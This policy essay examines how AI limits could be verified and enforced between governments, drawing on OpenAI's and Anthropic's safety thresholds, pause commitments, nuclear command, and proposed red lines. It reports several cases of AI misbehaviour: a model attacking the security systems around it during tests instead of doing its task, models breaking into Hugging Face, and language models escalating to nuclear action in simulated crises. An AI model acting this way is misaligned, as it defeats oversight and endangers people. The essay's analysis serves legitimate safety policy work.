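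OpenAI's threshold did have some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, but restarted it on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical. It then judged its own safeguards good enough to release Astra. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

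The tests of those safeguards also show a gap in the argument that capability limits follow the danger. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the better hacker. Under a limit based on ability alone, Astra would have counted as the greater danger. That might still be right, because a thief who stole the model could probably train away its good behaviour. But a treaty would have to state whether it limits the version the public can use or the version the company keeps.

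### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

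The company's main reason was that a developer who stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. OpenAI had made a similar exception the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's change was smaller than it looked, because a footnote in earlier versions already let the company relax its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They had never thought a pause was likely. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The Reagan administration had a similar reason to keep certifying that Pakistan had no bomb.

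The threshold for automated AI research also changed. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, then defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic added that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and it published a report on the model's risks anyway. But a government that saw a rival do the same would suspect the rival of raising the threshold to avoid crossing it.

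Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back without a fixed limit. By July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

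These episodes are weak evidence about how a state would respond to a threat to withhold chips, because neither company faced one. They do show that a developer is reluctant to keep to a burdensome limit when its rivals are free to ignore it. An agreement between governments could reduce that problem. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its case was weak when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one.

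### Automated AI research

Some policy researchers would set the threshold at AI that can do AI research, because progress might then become too fast for governments to respond. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose specifying how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure slowing down would be worthwhile, but they want the United States to be able to do it. Shifting resources suits a limit of degree better than a complete halt would, since a company slightly over the threshold could shift a small part of its budget.

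Measuring the threshold would be hard. Anthropic's remaining threshold is a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and in April the company had to clarify that it meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Governments would need to agree on a measure of progress, track it long enough to see the rate double, and then show that AI systems doing research had caused the change, since more chips could have a similar effect.

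AI companies hold much of the best information, so Fist and colleagues start with disclosure. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Whether a company has filed a report is a yes-or-no question, and a government can fine companies that don't file. But confidential reports to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government.

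A supplier could tie its threat to a model's public release, because anyone can then test the model. This would leave a gap, as a ban on nuclear tests does, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). Outsiders have almost no way to check this commitment, even though it looks like a clear yes-or-no limit.

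Nuclear weapons inspectors can usually measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked alike, although the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. A model's code gives no outward sign of whether the model would follow a launch order it had been told to refuse, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out. Even if a government let inspectors examine its nuclear command system, which is very unlikely, it could install different software the next day.

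The commitment is also incomplete. An officer may make the final decision but depend on a model to warn of an attack and suggest responses. War on the Rocks warns that such advice could favour escalation, or that a model could generate false evidence of a threat. In one set of simulated crises that Fujimoto and Benz review, all five language models escalated, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. So human control is partly a matter of degree and depends on how much time the officer has and how much he trusts the model.

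The statement included no means of verification or enforcement, but both governments will probably keep to it because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. A promise this easy to keep is poor evidence of what a threat could achieve. The broader understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 would be a harder test, because in conventional combat a force that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one.

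### Bans on other uses

When a customer uses a model over the internet, every request passes through the supplier's computers, so the supplier can see how the model is used and can refuse certain requests, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI already applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and it initially reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A country that relied on foreign models in this way could face small, quick penalties for small breaches. It could escape them by running its own copy of a model on its own network, where the supplier can't see how it is used, and armed forces have an obvious reason to prefer this.

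A powerful customer can also threaten a company to get its limits loosened. Anthropic's rules forbid using its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

The best-known proposal for international bans is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, but the organisers suggested examples, which vary a great deal in how easily outsiders could check them:

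| Suggested red line | Kind | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Yes-or-no | Almost nothing |
| No AI mass surveillance | Degree, since "mass" has no fixed meaning | Cameras and equipment purchases, but little of the analysis |
| No AI that can copy itself without human permission | Degree, since success depends on the model's tools and the defences it meets | Released models, but not secret ones |
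| No AI that poses as a human | Yes-or-no for each conversation | Any service open to the public |

At the start of December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The ban on posing as a human would be the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance by talking to the service. But no government would cut off another country's chips over a deceptive chatbot, so the penalty would have to be much smaller, such as blocking that one service.
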